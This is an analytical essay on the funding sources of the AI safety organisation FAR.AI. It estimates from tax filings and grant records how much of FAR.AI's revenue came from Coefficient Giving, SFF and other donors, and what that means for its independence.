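FAR.AI reports its large donors to the IRS in Schedule B, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990) (12/2024)* (2024) lets a charity like FAR.AI withhold their names and addresses from the public. Amounts are public unless they clearly identify the donor. Siviq's copy of the 2024 return blanks out the amounts as well as the donors' identities, but FAR.AI's own PDF is worth checking because it may include the amounts. A single entry of about $12 million would show that FAR.AI booked the whole regranting award in 2024.

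Even a complete Schedule B would leave some donors out. FAR.AI only has to list those who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions, a threshold of $465,093 in 2024. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for example, paid FAR.AI $300,000, so it would not have to be listed.

FAR.AI's application for tax-exempt status, Form 1023, may be more helpful for the early years, because the IRS does not keep donors' names in applications secret.

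### The public support test

Schedule A normally shows the percentage of a charity's support that comes from the public, but FAR.AI's doesn't yet. According to the IRS's *2008 Schedule A (Form 990 or 990-EZ) Instructions* (2008), a new charity has five tax years to establish its public support and must pass a public support test from the sixth year on. FAR.AI's short first period counts as a tax year, so its first percentage should appear in its 2027 return, due in 2028.

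The test works like this:

1. Add up the charity's support over five years, including gifts and investment income.
2. Count each private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2% of that total.
3. Count grants from governments and publicly supported charities in full.
4. Divide public support by total support.

The charity passes if the result is at least one third. If the result is lower but at least 10%, the charity can still pass by showing the IRS that it normally depends on the public in other ways. A charity that fails and does not qualify as a public charity on other grounds is a private foundation and has to file a different return.

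The exception in step 3 could greatly affect how much of FAR.AI's funding counts as public support. Its total support for 2022 to 2024 was $34,077,765, so the 2% limit would be $681,555. If one person gave FAR.AI $14 million directly, only $681,555 would count as public support. If the same person gave the money through a donor-advised fund, the fund's sponsor would be the giver. Because sponsors are usually public charities, and the limit does not generally apply to public charities' grants (Public Counsel, *Public Support Test 2020*, 2025), all $14 million could count.

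FAR.AI could therefore report a very high percentage for 2027 even if most of its money came from one source. The IRS said in 2017 that it was considering treating these grants as gifts from the donors who recommended them, so the rules may be different by then.

Schedule A of the 2024 return shows public support of $33,379,204, which is 98% of total support. That percentage is misleading because FAR.AI has not yet applied the 2% limit to its donors. It means only that nearly all of FAR.AI's support was something other than investment income.

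### How to match awards with payments

Often one organisation chooses a grant and another pays it. Coefficient Giving "recommends" its grants, and the money may come from Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) or a donor-advised fund. SFF similarly uses a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and sometimes others.

So the work has four steps:

1. Collect the awards that funders have announced, with their dates, purposes and lengths. In SFF's list, search the column for the receiving charity, because some grants to FAR.AI are under another project's name.
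2. Find payments to FAR.AI in givers' own returns. Public charities list their US grants in Schedule I, and private foundations list theirs in Form 990-PF. Grantable has already collected 25 payments from 14 givers.
3. Match the amounts, then check that the dates and purposes fit.
4. Count each match once, under the funder that chose the grant.

Three matches are exact:

| Award | Payment to FAR.AI | Amount |
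|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, general support, December 2022 | Silicon Valley Community Foundation, 2022 | $625,000 |
| SFF, general support, second half of 2022 | Founders Pledge, 2022 | $524,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, research projects, January 2024 | Good Ventures, 2024 | $645,750 |

Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* gives the amount and date of the $625,000 award. The $645,750 match is the strongest of the three because the stated purposes also agree. Good Ventures describes the award as paying for several alignment research projects, and its tax return lists the purpose as "independent AI alignment research projects".

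These matches show that a list of payers can be misleading. Grantable ranks National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation as FAR.AI's two largest funders, but both sponsor donor-advised funds. The $10.8 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation probably combines money from Coefficient Giving and SFF. Adding SFF's $524,000 to Founders Pledge's $524,000 would count the same gift twice.

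### The $14.4 million payment

The largest payment is harder to match. Grantable lists it under 2025 as $14,420,253 from National Philanthropic Trust. That is only about $20,000 more than the total of two Coefficient Giving awards from mid-2024, one of $12 million for regranting and one of $2.4 million for research projects.

The dates of the payment and the awards could match. The trust's financial year has usually run from July to June. If "2025" means the year that ended in June 2025, the trust could have paid the money as early as July 2024, just after Coefficient Giving recommended the awards. The first page of the trust's return shows the exact period. No other known funder of FAR.AI had announced anything close to this amount by then.

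But this is an inference, and a different combination comes even closer:

- Regranting award: $12,000,000
- Three-year award for FAR.Labs, paid in full: $1,700,000
- One third of the three-year award for general support: $720,000
- Total: $14,420,000, which is $253 less than the payment

In this version, the payment schedule would be odd, with one three-year award paid at once and another in yearly instalments. But it would help explain what happened to the $2.4 million award, which Coefficient Giving later cut to $680,000. Good Ventures has a payment of $676,180 listed under 2025, close to the reduced amount. If National Philanthropic Trust had already paid the full $2.4 million, FAR.AI would have had to return $1.72 million or agree to use it for something else.

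The six awards from 2024 can be split into instalments in several ways, so some combinations will come close to the total by chance. But both versions include the $12 million, and it is hard to get near the total without it. The trust probably paid the regranting award on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. The source of the other $2.4 million is much less certain.

### Coefficient Giving's share in 2024

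Coefficient Giving made six known awards to FAR.AI in 2024:

| Purpose | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | $12,000,000 | Not stated |
| Research projects (July) | $2,400,000, later $680,000 | Not stated |
| General support | $2,160,000 | Three years |
| Events and outreach | $1,800,000 | Two years |
| FAR.Labs | $1,700,000 | Three years |
| Research projects (January) | $645,750 | Not stated |
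| Total | $20,705,750 | |

FAR.AI reported contributions of $23,254,628, so the awards equal 89% of that amount. The share falls to 77% if the regranting award is left out of both figures, which is a better guide to who pays for FAR.AI's own work.

Both percentages assume that FAR.AI booked every award in full in 2024. It may have booked some of the multi-year money later, and may never have booked the full $2.4 million. The next table shows how much this assumption matters if the rest of the year's contributions came from other donors.

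| Assumption | Share of contributions | Share without regranting |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI booked all six awards in full | 89% | 77% |
| It booked $680,000 for the July research award | 82% | 62% |
| It booked only one year of each multi-year award | 74% | 46% |
| Both of these changes | 67% | 31% |

The lower estimates are right only if other donors gave much more than the available records show, up to $7.7 million in the last row. SFF recommended $963,000 in its 2024 round, including $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI hosted at the time. Grantable lists another $1.5 million for 2024 from donors other than Good Ventures and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Together, these come to about $2.5 million, almost exactly what the 89% estimate leaves for other donors.

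This check suggests that the true share was closer to 89% than to 67%. It isn't conclusive, because charities' grant lists don't include gifts directly from individuals, and some of the $2.5 million may be SFF's money counted twice.

### How the funding changed from 2022 to 2024

FAR.AI did not start out so dependent on Coefficient Giving.

| | 2022 (from October) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
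| Coefficient Giving | $625,000 (41%) | $956,000 (12%) | $20,705,750 (89%) |
| SFF | $524,000 (35%) | $3,555,000 (46%) | $963,000 (4%) |
| Other or unidentified | $358,686 (24%) | $3,137,387 (41%) | $1,585,878 (7%) |

The table lists awards by the year funders made them, so it has the same weaknesses as the 2024 estimate. The 2022 column is the most complete. Its two awards and a $300,000 transfer from FAR.AI's former fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, account for 96% of that period's revenue.

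Coefficient Giving's known awards in 2023 were small: $460,000 for general support, $280,000 for FAR.Labs and $166,500 for a workshop, according to Open Philanthropy. The table also includes $49,500 that Good Ventures paid for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger language models do worse on than smaller ones.

SFF recommended three grants in 2023, of $2,028,000, $1,063,000 and $464,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded all three. He does not choose each grant alone, because SFF uses independent assessors, but nearly half of FAR.AI's 2023 contributions may have come from him. FAR.AI's funding was already concentrated in 2023, though its main funder was different then.

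SFF may also have supported the project before FAR.AI existed. In the first half of 2022 it recommended $582,000 for a "Language Model Safety Fund" at Players Philanthropy Fund. Coefficient Giving's earliest grant to the Fund for Alignment Research was for similar work, so "Language Model Safety Fund" may be an earlier name for the same project.

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of their wealth, paid FAR.AI $2,038,304 between 2022 and 2024. It is less clear how much of this came from its own members. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists FAR.AI among the organisations the charity has vetted and funded. But $524,000 of the total was almost certainly SFF's, and the 2023 payment of $1,147,000 is large enough to include SFF's $1,063,000 grant as well. That leaves roughly $450,000 to $1.5 million from the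 members.

The next largest payment in 2023 was $400,100 from Manifold for Charity, to cover computing and other costs of research by Ethan Perez, one of the Fund's original leaders.

### The 2025 commitments

Coefficient Giving's awards grew again in 2025. It recommended $6,650,000 over two years for events and other field-building, apparently in April, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. In September it added the $28,675,000 over three years for research, bringing the total for the two awards to $35,325,000.

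FAR.AI described its 2025 fundraising differently. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it reported commitments of more than $30 million from "a diverse group of leading organizations". It named five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- SFF
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University
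- the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports.

The announcement does not give an amount for each funder. SFF's list shows $200,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, plus $719,000 in matching funds, which normally depend on how much other donors give. Longterm Wiki combines the two into a single grant of $919,000, which makes the matching funds look more certain than they were.

The amounts from Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the AI Safety Fund are harder to trace, but an upper limit can be estimated. If the total had reached $40 million, FAR.AI would probably have said so. Assuming it was below that, the other four funders gave less than $4.7 million between them, and Coefficient Giving's share was at least 88%. Even if FAR.AI left the April award out of its total, the September award alone would be at least 72%.

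Later tax records may show the missing amounts. A payment from CSET would probably be in Georgetown University's return, under the university's name.

### Independence and stability

FAR.AI argues that diversified funding helps it stay independent and cope with changes in what funders support. Some evidence supports this view. FAR.AI has at least five institutional supporters, including a university research centre, and most of its 2023 contributions came from donors other than Coefficient Giving. The regranting award makes it look more dependent than it is, because that money mostly pays for other people's research.

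But the number of funders is a poor guide to how much FAR.AI relies on each one. By the estimates above, Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money for FAR.AI's own work in 2024 and nearly all of its new commitments in 2025. Some of the other support comes from Moskovitz, whose foundation has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. SFF's 2026 round lists up to $875,000 for FAR.AI, including $771,000 from him.

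How much this affects FAR.AI's independence depends on whom it needs to be independent from. On its transparency page, FAR.AI contrasts philanthropy with the interests of for-profit AI developers. Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models, so relying on it is very different from relying on a company whose models FAR.AI tests. However, some of FAR.AI's funders have invested in an AI developer. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time. Donors who care about this could ask FAR.AI how it handles research on companies its funders have invested in.

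FAR.AI is less independent of Coefficient Giving itself. A funder this large can influence an organisation without giving instructions, because staff know which projects it is likely to renew. Most of Coefficient Giving's awards are also for particular programs. Only $2.16 million of the $20.7 million it awarded in 2024 was for general support, which FAR.AI could spend as it chose.

The 2025 awards make FAR.AI's funding more stable in the short term. Spread evenly, they provide about $12.9 million a year while both are running, 50% more than FAR.AI spent in 2024. The greater risk comes when they end, which should be around April 2027 for the events award and September 2028 for the research award. Replacing them would be difficult, since even the full $919,000 from SFF in 2025 would cover only about 7% of the $12.9 million. Coefficient Giving could also change an award before it ends, as it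 did with the $2.4 million for research projects.
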